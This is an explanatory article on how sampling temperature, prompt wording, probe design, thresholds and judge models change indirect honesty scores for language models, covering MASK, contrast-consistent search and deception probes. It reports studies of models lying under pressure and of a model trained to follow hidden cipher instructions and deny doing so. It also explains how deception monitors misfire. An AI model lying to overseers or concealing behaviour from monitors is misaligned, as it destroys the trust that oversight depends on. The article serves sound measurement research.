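# How decoding, prompts, probe design and model choice change indirect honesty scores

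## What indirect honesty scores measure and which choices enter them

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes text one small unit, or token, at a time. An indirect honesty score is a number meant to show how honest a language model is, computed without labels of which answers are true or honest. Researchers may repeat a question and look for contradictions, compare the model's answer under pressure with its answer to a neutral question, ask it afterwards whether it lied, or take measurements inside the network while it answers.

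AI developers publish some of these scores in their safety reports, next to the scores of other models. Each score depends on the model and on the evaluators' choices: how random to make the output, how to word the prompts, and which part of the network to measure. If those choices determine which of two models scores higher, the comparison is weak evidence about which model is more honest.

### Honesty and accuracy

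Honesty is saying what one believes, whereas accuracy is being right. Someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, and says so, is honest but inaccurate. A salesman who praises a car's gearbox when he knows it is bad is dishonest, no matter how much he knows about cars.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, put this into symbols. Write B for the model's belief and S for its statement. The model lies if S differs from B and it intends the receiver to accept S as true. It is inaccurate if B differs from the ground truth. The ground truth plays no part in the test for lying, which is why one can in principle measure honesty without an answer key. (Ren and colleagues do not check intent case by case. They wrote scenarios in which a false statement would plausibly mislead somebody.)

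Across 27 models, the same researchers found that accuracy tended to rise with the computing power spent on training (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Using a test of factual correctness to measure honesty would therefore have made the larger models look more honest when they were only better informed.

Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, so researchers measure a stand-in called the elicited belief, which is the answer a model gives under a neutral prompt. Some papers use "honesty" in a different sense. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) measures "epistemic honesty", or how readily a model admits the limits of its knowledge. Part of that measure is whether the model's stated confidence tracks its correctness, which requires an answer key, so it falls outside the definition used here.

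Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, argue that honesty matters most where nobody can check the answers, for instance when a model knows more than its overseers or when the question concerns its own goals. In one test case, they trained a version of Claude to follow instructions written in a cipher and to deny doing so. An overseer who cannot read the cipher cannot tell from the denial alone whether it is honest. Wang and colleagues therefore barred their methods from using labelled examples of the task under test, but allowed labels from unrelated material, such as lists of plain facts. Many of the scores below follow the same rule.

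### Scores computed from a model's answers

The oldest idea is to look for contradictions, which show that something is wrong even when the right answer is unknown. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to decisions that people cannot easily grade. They found a chess engine that gave opposing evaluations to equivalent boards, and an AI judge that granted a defendant bail only after they added a felony to the defendant's record.

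Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, turned contradiction into a number. They put each question to a model 20 times, and a second language model, the judge, sorted the answers into groups that no single speaker could sincerely hold together. The score is the entropy of the grouping,

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If all 20 answers agree, H is 0. One dissenting answer gives about 0.20, and an even split between two positions gives 0.69. Asked to say who it was, GPT-4.1 took the same position every time. A version that other researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on insecure code gave five incompatible identities.

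Graham and colleagues designed this measure to test coherence, and it is only indirect evidence about honesty. A model that tells the same lie 20 times gets a perfect score. A sincere model may also vary its answers because the question is ambiguous or because it has no preference between the options. Graham and colleagues chose their 175 questions to make both explanations unlikely. Evaluators can also change the context instead of repeating the same question. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before the question and measured how far the distribution of answers shifted.

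A score of the second kind sets a statement against an elicited belief. MASK is the best-known example, and it works in three steps.

1. The evaluators give the model a pressure prompt, a scenario in which a false statement would serve some goal. In separate conversations they ask about the same fact neutrally, three times over, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions.
2. A judge model translates each answer into a position on a fixed proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.
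3. A program compares the positions. If the pressured statement contradicts a stable belief, the example counts as a lie.

Suppose the pressure prompt has the model draft a speech for an official who wants to boast about low poverty. If the model gives a rate below 5% in the speech but above 5% in every neutral answer, it lied. The honesty score is 1 − P(lie), the share of examples without a lie, so evasive answers and cases with no stable belief raise the score. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic pipeline's labels matched theirs on 86.4%.

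Researchers can also ask the model directly whether it lied. After GPT-4o had answered the pressure prompts, Ren and colleagues sent a follow-up that invited it to drop its role and say whether its last answer had been true. Its replies matched the MASK verdict in 83.6% of the cases with a clear verdict. The score under this method would be the share of answers that the model later labels as lies. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used a less direct method, which asked unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and trained a classifier on the replies.

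One weakness of confessions is that a model can be wrong about itself. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) questioned ordinary models about four hidden behaviours that none of them had been trained to show. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Counting confessions would have made Llama look several times worse than the Qwen models, though its false confessions have more to do with poor self-knowledge than with lying.

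### Scores computed from a model's activations

The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, then changes that list in a series of processing stages called layers. An activation is the list for a particular token at a particular layer. The number of layers differs between models. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) covers four of Google's Gemma 3 models and lists 26 layers for the smallest and 62 for the largest.

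A probe is a small classifier, or a direction, that reads a property from these activations. The simplest and most common kind, a linear probe, is a weighted sum:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b.

The h's are the numbers in the activation, and the w's and b are constants that the researchers fit to examples. A high s is meant to indicate deception.

The examples usually come from contrast pairs, two inputs that differ only in the property the probe should find. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) placed a simple statement about blue whales in the model's reply after each of two framing prompts, one instructing the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. They recorded the activations at one layer, left out the last five tokens so that the probe could not pick up on whether the finished statement was true, and fitted the weights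 that best told the two framings apart. The only label is which framing prompt came before the text, which the researchers know because they put it there. Some methods, including contrast-consistent search, don't use even this label.

For each new answer, the evaluators average s over its tokens and count the answer as deceptive if the average is above a threshold. Cooney and colleagues set their threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary, harmless replies. If the same probe and threshold flag 12 of a model's 100 answers, the model's score is 12%.

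### The choices in a protocol

The protocol is the full set of choices behind a score: decoding, prompts, layer, tokens, probe type, threshold and judge. Decoding turns the network's output into text. At each step the network gives every possible next token a number, its logit, and the software draws a token with odds that depend on the logits. Temperature is the number that divides the logits before the draw, and higher values make the output more varied. The table shows where each choice can enter, and its last row adds a counting rule that evaluators often don't state prominently.

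| Choice | Consistency between answers | Statement against elicited belief | Follow-up question | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Directly, since the score measures the spread of sampled answers | Through the statement and through the belief | Through the answer, and through the reply if the evaluators sample it | Only through the text the model writes; no effect on fixed text |
| Prompts | Wording of the question, added context | Pressure prompt, neutral prompt, system prompt | Wording of the follow-up | Framing prompts in training, and the prompts before the scored answers |
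| Judge | Groups the answers | Assigns each answer a position | Seldom needed for yes-or-no replies | Not needed for the score |
| Layer, tokens, probe type | No effect | No effect | Only if a probe reads the reply | All three |
| Threshold | Only if someone wants a pass mark | None in MASK, which counts categories | Only if the reply is a probability | Fixes the share of flagged answers |
| Evasive answers | Can pass as consistent | Count as honest, or drop out | Unclear replies need a rule | Get a value like any other text |

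Indirect honesty scores can depend on small methodological decisions. *PICon* (2026), a test of whether chatbots keep up an assigned persona, lowers the score of a persona that keeps declining to answer, because repeated refusals would otherwise count as perfect consistency. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) ran MASK with the original code but a cheaper judge model, which it discloses in an appendix. The change may well be harmless, but a reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell.

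### The score and the detector's accuracy

All the scores so far can be computed without knowing which answers were lies, but checking whether a score can be trusted requires that knowledge. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case (here, a lie) above a random negative case (here, an honest answer). A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

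In an example with five answers, a probe gives the three lies 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and the two honest answers 0.5 and 0.2. The lie ranks higher in five of the six pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. With the threshold at 0.55, the probe flags two of the five answers, so the score is 40%.

If a change in the protocol adds 0.3 to every value, the ranking and the AUROC of 0.83 stay the same, but the probe flags four answers and the score doubles to 80%. The AUROC can also change while the score stays the same. If the two highest of the original values belonged to the honest answers and the three lowest to the lies, the score would still be 40%, but the AUROC would fall to 0.

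This matters because most published sensitivity studies track AUROC. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on one model, varying the framing prompts, the training facts, the tokens and the layer. The framing prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC and the layer explained 2.7%. If AUROC changes on a fixed set of answers, some lies and some honest answers must have changed places in the ranking, so the result shows that the values behind the score are sensitive to the framing prompts. It doesn't show how much the share of flagged answers would change. A small effect on AUROC also doesn't guarantee a stable score, as the example with the added 0.3 shows.

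Cooney and colleagues give an example of this gap. They tested one type of probe on models told to lie and on models trained to lie, fitting it separately for each model. Its median AUROC was 0.91 on the models told to lie and 0.75 on those trained to lie, which still shows a fair ability to rank lies above honest answers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it cleared at a set threshold, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, barely better than chance. They also found that the released code for an earlier, widely cited probe set the threshold differently from the published description. Correcting this cut the share of lies the earlier probe caught on one dataset from 96% to 73.2%. Changing the threshold cannot alter the AUROC, because it leaves every score unchanged.

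An AUROC also depends on its labels, which often record something other than honesty. Wu and colleagues report 0.917 for their context-shifting score on a set of arithmetic problems, against 0.861 for plain resampling, 0.841 for paraphrasing and 0.532 for the model's own stated confidence. These figures measure how well each score predicts correct answers. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, saw a probe's AUROC drop from 0.815 to 0.650 when they asked the model whether an answer was incorrect instead of whether it was correct, but their labels also record correctness.

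Good labels of honesty are scarce, and Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field does not yet have the examples it needs. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who falsely assures the President that all documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would count the answer as a lie, but Smith and colleagues think it may be closer to fiction. A prompt can also change what the model believes, in which case a contradiction between two contexts is not a lie. These doubts also apply to the MASK score itself, which relies on the same reading of the scenario.

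### Levels and ranks

Suppose three models score 80, 70 and 60 under one protocol and 65, 55 and 45 under another. Each score is 15 points lower under the second protocol, but the same model ranks as most honest under both. If release required a score of at least 60, all three models would pass under the first protocol and only one under the second.

If the second protocol had given 55, 65 and 45, the order would have changed as well. When a change of prompt causes this, statisticians call it a model-by-prompt interaction, which is the part of score variation that arises because models respond differently to the same change of prompt. A uniform shift distorts only comparisons of score levels, but an interaction can also distort comparisons of rank, and adding the same constant to every score won't correct it.

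In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the rank of a programming model from Meta depended on whether the judge saw its reasoning. On a version of the MASK score that counts only examples with a known belief, the model got 44.8%, the lowest of four models, when the judge saw only the final answer, and 55.5%, the second highest, when the judge also saw the reasoning. A system prompt with instructions for careful reasoning added another 12 to 13 points in either setting. Some of the gaps to the neighbouring models are within the margin of error, and gpt-oss-120b, from OpenAI, was far ahead in both comparisons at 87.3%. The report gives results in both settings only for Meta's model, so these figures don't show whether the other three would have gained as much. A crossed design, which measures every model under every combination of the choices, would show this.

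The counting rule alone can reverse a ranking. In the full MASK results, Llama 3.1 8B lied in 23.5% of examples and the larger Llama 3.1 70B in 43.5%, so the small model scores much higher on 1 − P(lie). But if the score is the share of explicitly honest answers in the same run, the large model ranks higher, with 27.1% against 18.8%. The small model evaded or had no stable belief in more than half of the examples, so the ranking depends on whether the score counts those examples as honest.

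Different laboratories sometimes report similar scores for the same model. For Llama 3.3 70B, the MASK paper's figures imply a score of 55.1%, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives 54.7%, and *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives 53.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first two sources are about 20 points apart, at 76.5% and 56.2%. Shanghai AI Lab's written formula leaves out evasive answers, which would lower the score of a model that evades as much as this one. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the same formula applied to the MASK paper's counts would give Llama 3.3 70B about 35%, far below the 54.7% that Shanghai AI Lab reports.

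## Three views on whether a score describes the model or the measurement

The close agreement on Llama 3.3 70B suggests that the MASK score describes the model, but the gap on Llama 3.1 8B suggests that it describes the measurement.

- On the stable-trait view, a model has a more or less fixed level of honesty. The protocol adds noise, and averaging removes it.
- On the prominence view, the score reflects whatever the protocol makes stand out, which may have nothing to do with honesty.
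- On the joint view, the score belongs to a model and a protocol together, so a comparison of two models holds only within one design.

### The stable-trait view

The stable-trait view requires something inside the model that stays the same while prompts and outputs change. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for this by trying to find what a model represents as true without relying on its outputs, which may be false, or on human labels, which may be wrong.

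Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is based on the idea that truth obeys a rule that few other features obey. A clear-cut question cannot have both "yes" and "no" as its answer, so the probabilities of the two answers should add up to 1. This rule is called negation consistency. A direction in the activations that follows it may be the one that represents truth, and researchers can find that direction without an answer key. CCS has four steps.

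1. Write each question twice, once with each answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻).
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, because the probe would otherwise just detect which word came last.
3. Take a linear probe and squeeze its output into the range from 0 to 1. The result, p(x), is meant to be the probability that text x is true.
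4. Choose the probe's weights so that the following loss, averaged over all questions, is as small as possible:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything would make this term zero, so Burns and colleagues added the confidence term, which is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0. The table shows the loss for the question about cats under four possible probes.

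| p("Yes" text) | p("No" text) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

CCS gets its answer by averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). The probe in the top row gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, which means yes, and the probe in the bottom row gives 0.15, which means no. Both probes have the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues picked the end that gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels, and sketched a method that doesn't need them.

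CCS estimates a model's beliefs, and counting how often the model's statements contradict the probe's answers would give an indirect honesty score. That score would depend heavily on which end of the probe is taken to mean "true", since a probe that contradicts 20% of a model's statements contradicts 80% of them when its answers are reversed. Burns and colleagues did not try scoring honesty this way because they knew of no test in which models actively lied, but they proposed lie detection as a good stress test.

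They did test whether the probe's answers were correct. Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, after a correction for their bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. (They left a sixth model out of the average because it had trained on most of the datasets.)

The best evidence for a stable belief comes from misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of the UnifiedQA model's output fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS, a probe of the same model's activations, barely changed (82.1% to 83.8%). However, the unusual format may have caused the drop, because the models behaved much the same when the earlier questions had correct answers. The probe was also stable only on activations from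 UnifiedQA's encoder, the part that reads the input. On activations from the decoder, which writes the output, its accuracy dropped from 81.0% to 73.5%.

The direction also carried over between tasks. A probe fitted to Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on the other datasets, slightly better than probes fitted to each dataset separately. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is a salient feature of the activations and fairly easy to find. In *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns (2022) added that methods that don't need labels scale better than those that do, and might one day recover beliefs beyond human knowledge.

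If this is right, disagreement between protocols is noise that averaging can reduce. Suppose each measurement equals the model's true level plus independent noise of about 10 points. The average of n measurements is then off by about 10/√n points, so 25 measurements bring the error down to about 2. Burns and colleagues took a similar approach. They averaged over 8 to 13 prompts for each dataset, and they fitted each probe ten times and kept the fit with the lowest loss.

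### The prominence view

Averaging removes noise, but it does not help if the probe tracks something other than truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) argue that this can easily happen, because negation consistency is not unique to truth. They prove two theorems about the CCS loss.

The first theorem is that a probe can attain the best possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no feature of the questions, however irrelevant. For example, suppose the questions are numbered, and h is 1 for odd-numbered questions and 0 for even-numbered ones. The proof uses the probe defined by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h.

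- The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.
- The confidence term is min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because h is either 0 or 1, so one of the two numbers is always 0.
- The loss is therefore 0. It is a sum of squares and cannot go lower.
- The probe's answer is the average of h and 1 − (1 − h), which is h.

This probe answers "yes" to every odd-numbered question and "no" to every even-numbered one, and no probe for truth can have a lower loss. The same proof works for any other way of splitting the questions in two.

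The second theorem starts from a fitted probe. For any list of yes-or-no answers, another probe gives those answers with exactly the same loss. This second probe replaces p with 1 − p for both texts of every pair where the fitted probe's answer differs from the one on the list. For the question about cats, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the answer changes from 0.85 to 0.15. The sum of the two probabilities is as far from 1 as before, so the consistency term stays the same. So does the confidence term, if it rewards outputs near 1 as well as outputs near 0. Farquhar and colleagues used this symmetric version because the original favours low outputs for no good reason.

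A low loss is thus no evidence that a probe has found the model's beliefs. But the theorems show only that the unwanted probes exist. They allow p to be any function, whereas a real CCS probe has to apply one set of weights to every question. It can follow odd and even numbers only if the activations encode them in a suitable way, and even then training may find a different probe. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the result of training depends on factors such as the prompt, the optimiser and the model, so the rest of their case is experimental.

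In the "Banana/Shed" experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used film reviews and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The normal prompt turns each review into a pair of texts, one ending by calling its sentiment positive and the other by calling it negative. For the modified prompt, they added "Banana" after both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" after both texts for the other half. They took activations from layer 30 of 80 and fitted 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. They also ran two simpler methods: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means, which sorts the data into clusters.

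All the methods classified the reviews well under the normal prompt. With the extra words, their accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. PCA and k-means separated Banana from Shed instead. A substantial number of the 50 CCS probes did the same with 100% accuracy, while others did not.

CCS can learn a probe that depends on a word found in both halves of a pair by combining that word with the label. A probe that simply detected "Shed" would give both texts a 1 and incur a heavy consistency penalty. The probe that gets a low loss instead gives a high value to "positive" followed by "Shed" and to "negative" followed by "Banana". A probe for truth has the same form and does equally well on the loss, with high values for "positive" after a favourable review and "negative" after an unfavourable one.

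Real datasets don't have "Banana" at the end of their questions, so another experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everybody copies. Each review was followed by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and then by an answer attributed to the model. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues say the probes might have found a representation of what Alice believes, or only a record of whether the two words in the prompt matched.

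In either case, an honesty score built on such a probe would be badly wrong. Alice's opinions are random, so they are right about half the time. A model that judged every review correctly and reported its judgment would contradict the probe on about half the reviews and look dishonest. A model that always repeated Alice's opinion would get a perfect score.

The effect was weaker when the distraction was less explicit. In another experiment, Alice gave wrong answers only for texts about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes matched her answers on those texts, while PCA and k-means remained mostly correct.

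### Why prominent features win

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, fitted CCS probes to Llama 2 7B with one of the two loss terms removed. On five datasets where full CCS reached accuracies of 87% to 100%, probes fitted with only the consistency term reached 60% to 70%, and probes fitted with only the confidence term reached 81% to 100%. The consistency term, which encodes the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true, therefore contributed less to accuracy than the confidence term, which had looked like a safeguard against probes that give every statement a probability of 50%.

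The confidence term rewards outputs near 0 or 1. For weights of a given size, the probe gets such outputs by pointing along a direction in which the activations vary a lot, as they do along the directions of prominent features. Schouten and Bloem propose keeping consistency but measuring it relative to the amount of variation, because where the activations barely vary, both probabilities sit close to 0.5 and add up to 1 automatically.

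Their results also give the stable-trait view some support. Across 30 random starts per dataset, the probes were 99% accurate on simple statements about cities nearly every time. On SNLI, a dataset of logical inferences, their accuracy averaged 71%, with a standard deviation of 14 points. Schouten and Bloem trace the unreliable cases to datasets whose pairs differ in more than one feature, so pairs that differ in only one feature can give a stable result.

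Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, also put the weight on the data. CCS answers "yes" if p(x⁺) is greater than p(x⁻), and for a linear probe this reduces to

w·(h⁺ − h⁻) > 0,

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations of the two texts and w is the list of weights. Only the difference within the pair counts. Several other loss functions did about as well as the original, and Fry and colleagues credit the success of CCS to the contrast pairs. They also advise against reading its outputs as probabilities. On one dataset, the outputs from UnifiedQA's encoder looked much more confident than those from its decoder, but the encoder probe was right 52% of the time and the decoder probe 98%.

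The experiments with Alice used models that are now old. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on Llama 3.1 8B with a wider range of methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They gave the model a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem and added a distracting feature to one of the two at random. When the feature was a character who agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within 5 points of their normal accuracy when the feature was extra punctuation, and within 2 points when it was a change of tense.

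So the prominence view does not hold for every feature. To mislead a method, a distraction has to be about as salient as truth, but some natural ones are. Canavan and colleagues also used political statements with two unrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. They asked about correctness, but nearly every method gave answers that matched political leaning better.

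They also tried the remedy that the stable-trait view recommends and combined the predictions of 128 or 256 probes. This helped in some cases, including the political statements, where only combinations of PCA probes avoided the general failure, but it was not reliable. Averaging cancels independent errors, but probes that all follow the same salient feature make the same errors. In real use nobody would notice these errors, because there are no labels to check against.

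Farquhar and colleagues doubt that adding more consistency rules would rule out the distractions. To predict text from the internet, a model has to represent what all sorts of people believe, and the beliefs of a political group or a fictional character can be as consistent as the model's own. Burns had suggested that there would be only a few such sets of beliefs, so researchers could inspect each one, but Farquhar and colleagues expect many.

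These experiments are about probes, but scores based on answers face a similar worry, since a model may treat a MASK scenario as fiction.

### The joint view

A score can also depend on the pairing of model and protocol, in the way that one student does better in written exams and another in oral ones. Statisticians write this as a sum:

score = average + model effect + prompt effect + model-by-prompt interaction + error

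The overall average covers all models and prompts. The model effect is how far a model's average score across all prompts lies above or below the overall average. The prompt effect is how far a prompt raises or lowers the average score across all models. The interaction is what remains for a particular model under a particular prompt, apart from the error from using a limited number of test questions. Here are invented honesty scores for two models and two prompts, with that error left out.

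| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Model B | 66 | 70 | 68 |
| Mean | 73 | 65 | 69 |

The overall average is 69. Model A has an effect of +1 and model B of −1. Prompt 1 has an effect of +4 and prompt 2 of −4. Without an interaction, model A would score 69 + 1 + 4 = 74 under prompt 1. It scores 80, so the interaction is +6. The same calculation gives −6 for model A under prompt 2, −6 for model B under prompt 1 and +6 for model B under prompt 2.

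Model A therefore leads by 14 points under prompt 1 and trails by 10 under prompt 2. The model effects give A a 2-point advantage under both prompts. The interaction adds 12 points to that advantage under prompt 1 and subtracts 12 from it under prompt 2.

Suppose an evaluator who has used only prompt 1 wants a more certain result. If each score is the percentage of test questions answered honestly, the 14-point gap has a standard error of about 6 points with 100 questions per model and about 0.6 points with 10,000. With 10,000 questions, model A's lead seems certain, but another evaluator who uses prompt 2 and the same number of questions will be just as sure that model B leads. Adding questions shrinks the error term but doesn't change the interaction, because each evaluator uses the same prompt for every question.

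More prompts do help. Suppose each prompt moves the gap by 12 points, up or down at random. The average over k prompts is then off by about 12/√k points. With 36 prompts that is 2 points, which is as large as the average gap between these two models.

According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), such averaging makes sense only when the prompts are variants of one measurement, with the same task, inserted material, answer format, amount of reasoning and way of scoring. Averaging over them within one design reduces the variation from wording, test questions and repeated runs. It does not reduce differences due to temperature or scoring method, so evaluators have to average across designs or report how much the result changes between them. By this standard, a MASK pressure prompt and a follow-up question about lying are separate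 measurements, and their average has no clear meaning.

The clearest demonstration of an interaction comes from a neighbouring field. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied probes for evaluation awareness, meant to detect whether a model registers that someone is testing it. Researchers build these probes, like many deception probes, from contrast pairs. Noël wrote six framing prompts that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, and combined them in all 36 ways around identical task texts. Two probe directions built with the same pair of framings from separate halves of the texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two built with different framings had a similarity of only 0.37.

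Noël then asked whether larger models score higher, using four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The correlation between score and size was positive for 21 of the 36 combinations and negative for 15, and it ranged from −0.99 to +0.94. Two earlier studies had disagreed about the sign of this correlation, and both results lie within that range. The order of the models must have changed with the prompt, because a uniform shift in the scores could not produce this pattern.

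A correlation across four models is fragile, and Noël calculates that chance alone would often produce both positive and negative correlations. But when Noël split the test questions into halves, a framing that favoured large models in one half tended to do so in the other, so the pattern comes from the framings. Correlations of both signs also appeared in two more model families, Qwen3 and OLMo 2. The result applies to honesty only by analogy, because Noël measured a different property and scored it by how well a probe separates labelled examples.

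Lie detection provides some direct evidence, on a much smaller scale. Cooney and colleagues fitted probes to the model's reply to a follow-up question and tried three wordings: whether it had lied, whether it was being honest and whether its answer was truthful. The median balanced accuracy was 0.82 for the question about lying and 0.79 for each of the others. The average effect was small, much as the stable-trait view would predict. But the alternatives did better than the original wording on some models, such as Qwen 3.5 4B, and worse on others, such as DeepSeek-V3.2.

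The joint view does not replace the prominence view. If every prompt in a study makes the same irrelevant feature stand out, and models differ in how strongly they represent it, that difference will show up as a stable model effect. The ranking of models will then be repeatable even though it is unrelated to honesty.

### Where the views part

Much of the dispute depends on how large the interactions are. If they are small compared with the differences between models, a single sensible prompt is enough and the stable-trait view is right for practical purposes. Noël found that differences between models changed far more with the framing prompt than with the test question. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used five methods to elicit eight models' preferences about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down. Most of the difference between the models' preferences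 came from the combination of model, method and outcome. Neither study measured honesty, and estimates from small studies can be very uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used five models to estimate the share of variation in safety scores that reflects stable differences between models, and its 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88.

It is also unclear whether one protocol can be fair to all models, because the same text may not test every model in the same way. Gemma 2 has no separate place for a system prompt, so Noël had to put the instruction into the user's message for that model only. Hung got usable answers 71.9% of the time when asking for an exchange rate between outcomes, and 92.3% of the time when using a scale described in words. Three models, including Claude, gave so many unusable answers that Hung had to leave them out of the main analysis. If a benchmark counts evasive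 answers as honest, as MASK does, a prompt that one model tends to refuse would raise that model's score.

The alternative is to adapt the protocol to each model. Burns and colleagues did this by using the encoder for some models and the decoder for others, depending on which generally gave the lower loss. Someone who believes in a stable trait will welcome this, since it measures each model with the method that suits it best. On the joint view, it creates a new problem, because a difference between two models' scores may now come from their different protocols.

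A related disagreement is about whether a probe still measures the same thing after a model is trained further. Farquhar and colleagues ran the Alice experiment on T5-11B and on a version of it fine-tuned to follow instructions. Mentioning Alice's opinion once was enough to make the probes track it in the original model, but the fine-tuned version required several mentions. With one mention, the same procedure could therefore detect Alice's opinion before fine-tuning and the sentiment of the review afterward. An honesty score built on the probe could then change even if the model had become no more or less honest.

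Fitting a new probe after each stage of training does not settle whether a score describes the model or the measurement, since these probes were already fitted separately for each model. Keeping the old probe assumes that its direction still represents the same thing. On the stable-trait view, a careful evaluator can find the truth direction again at every checkpoint. On the prominence view, each new fit may land on a different feature. On the joint view, the old and refitted probes are two protocols, and one may show that training made the model more honest when the other does not.

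## Does sampling temperature change the score?

Temperature changes any score that measures how much sampled answers vary, because raising it makes answers vary more. Its effect on lying rates is harder to predict. The few experiments on it have mixed results, and some measured something other than honesty.

### The effect on a single question

The software turns the logits into probabilities with the formula

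pᵢ = exp(lᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ/T),

where lᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. If a question has only two possible one-token answers, only the gap between their logits matters. With a gap of 2, the preferred answer has probability 1/(1 + e^(−2/T)). Two samples agree if both give the preferred answer or both give the other one, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². At temperature 1 that is 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.79.

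| Temperature | Probability of the preferred answer | Two samples agree | Three samples agree | Entropy | Other answer appears in ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 96% | 95% | 0.09 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 79% | 69% | 0.37 | 72% |
| 2 | 0.73 | 61% | 41% | 0.58 | 96% |

The model is the same in all three rows. An evaluator who scores its consistency at temperature 0.5 will find it very coherent, while one who uses temperature 2 will find that its entropy is close to 0.69, the maximum for two answers.

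A lying rate, by contrast, can rise, fall or stay the same as temperature increases, because higher temperatures push every question towards an even split between honest answers and lies. If the preferred answer is honest, the model lies 2%, 12% and 27% of the time at the three temperatures. If the preferred answer is a lie, it lies 98%, 88% and 73% of the time. A test with equal numbers of these two kinds of question would give a lying rate of 50% at every temperature, even though the individual answers become much less predictable.

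Temperature can also change which of two models scores as more honest. Suppose model A gives the honest answer a higher logit than the dishonest one on 80% of questions and model B does so on 75%, but the gap between the two logits is always 2 for A and 6 for B. Close to temperature 0, A lies on 20% of questions and B on 25%. At temperature 1, A lies on 27% and B still lies on 25%.

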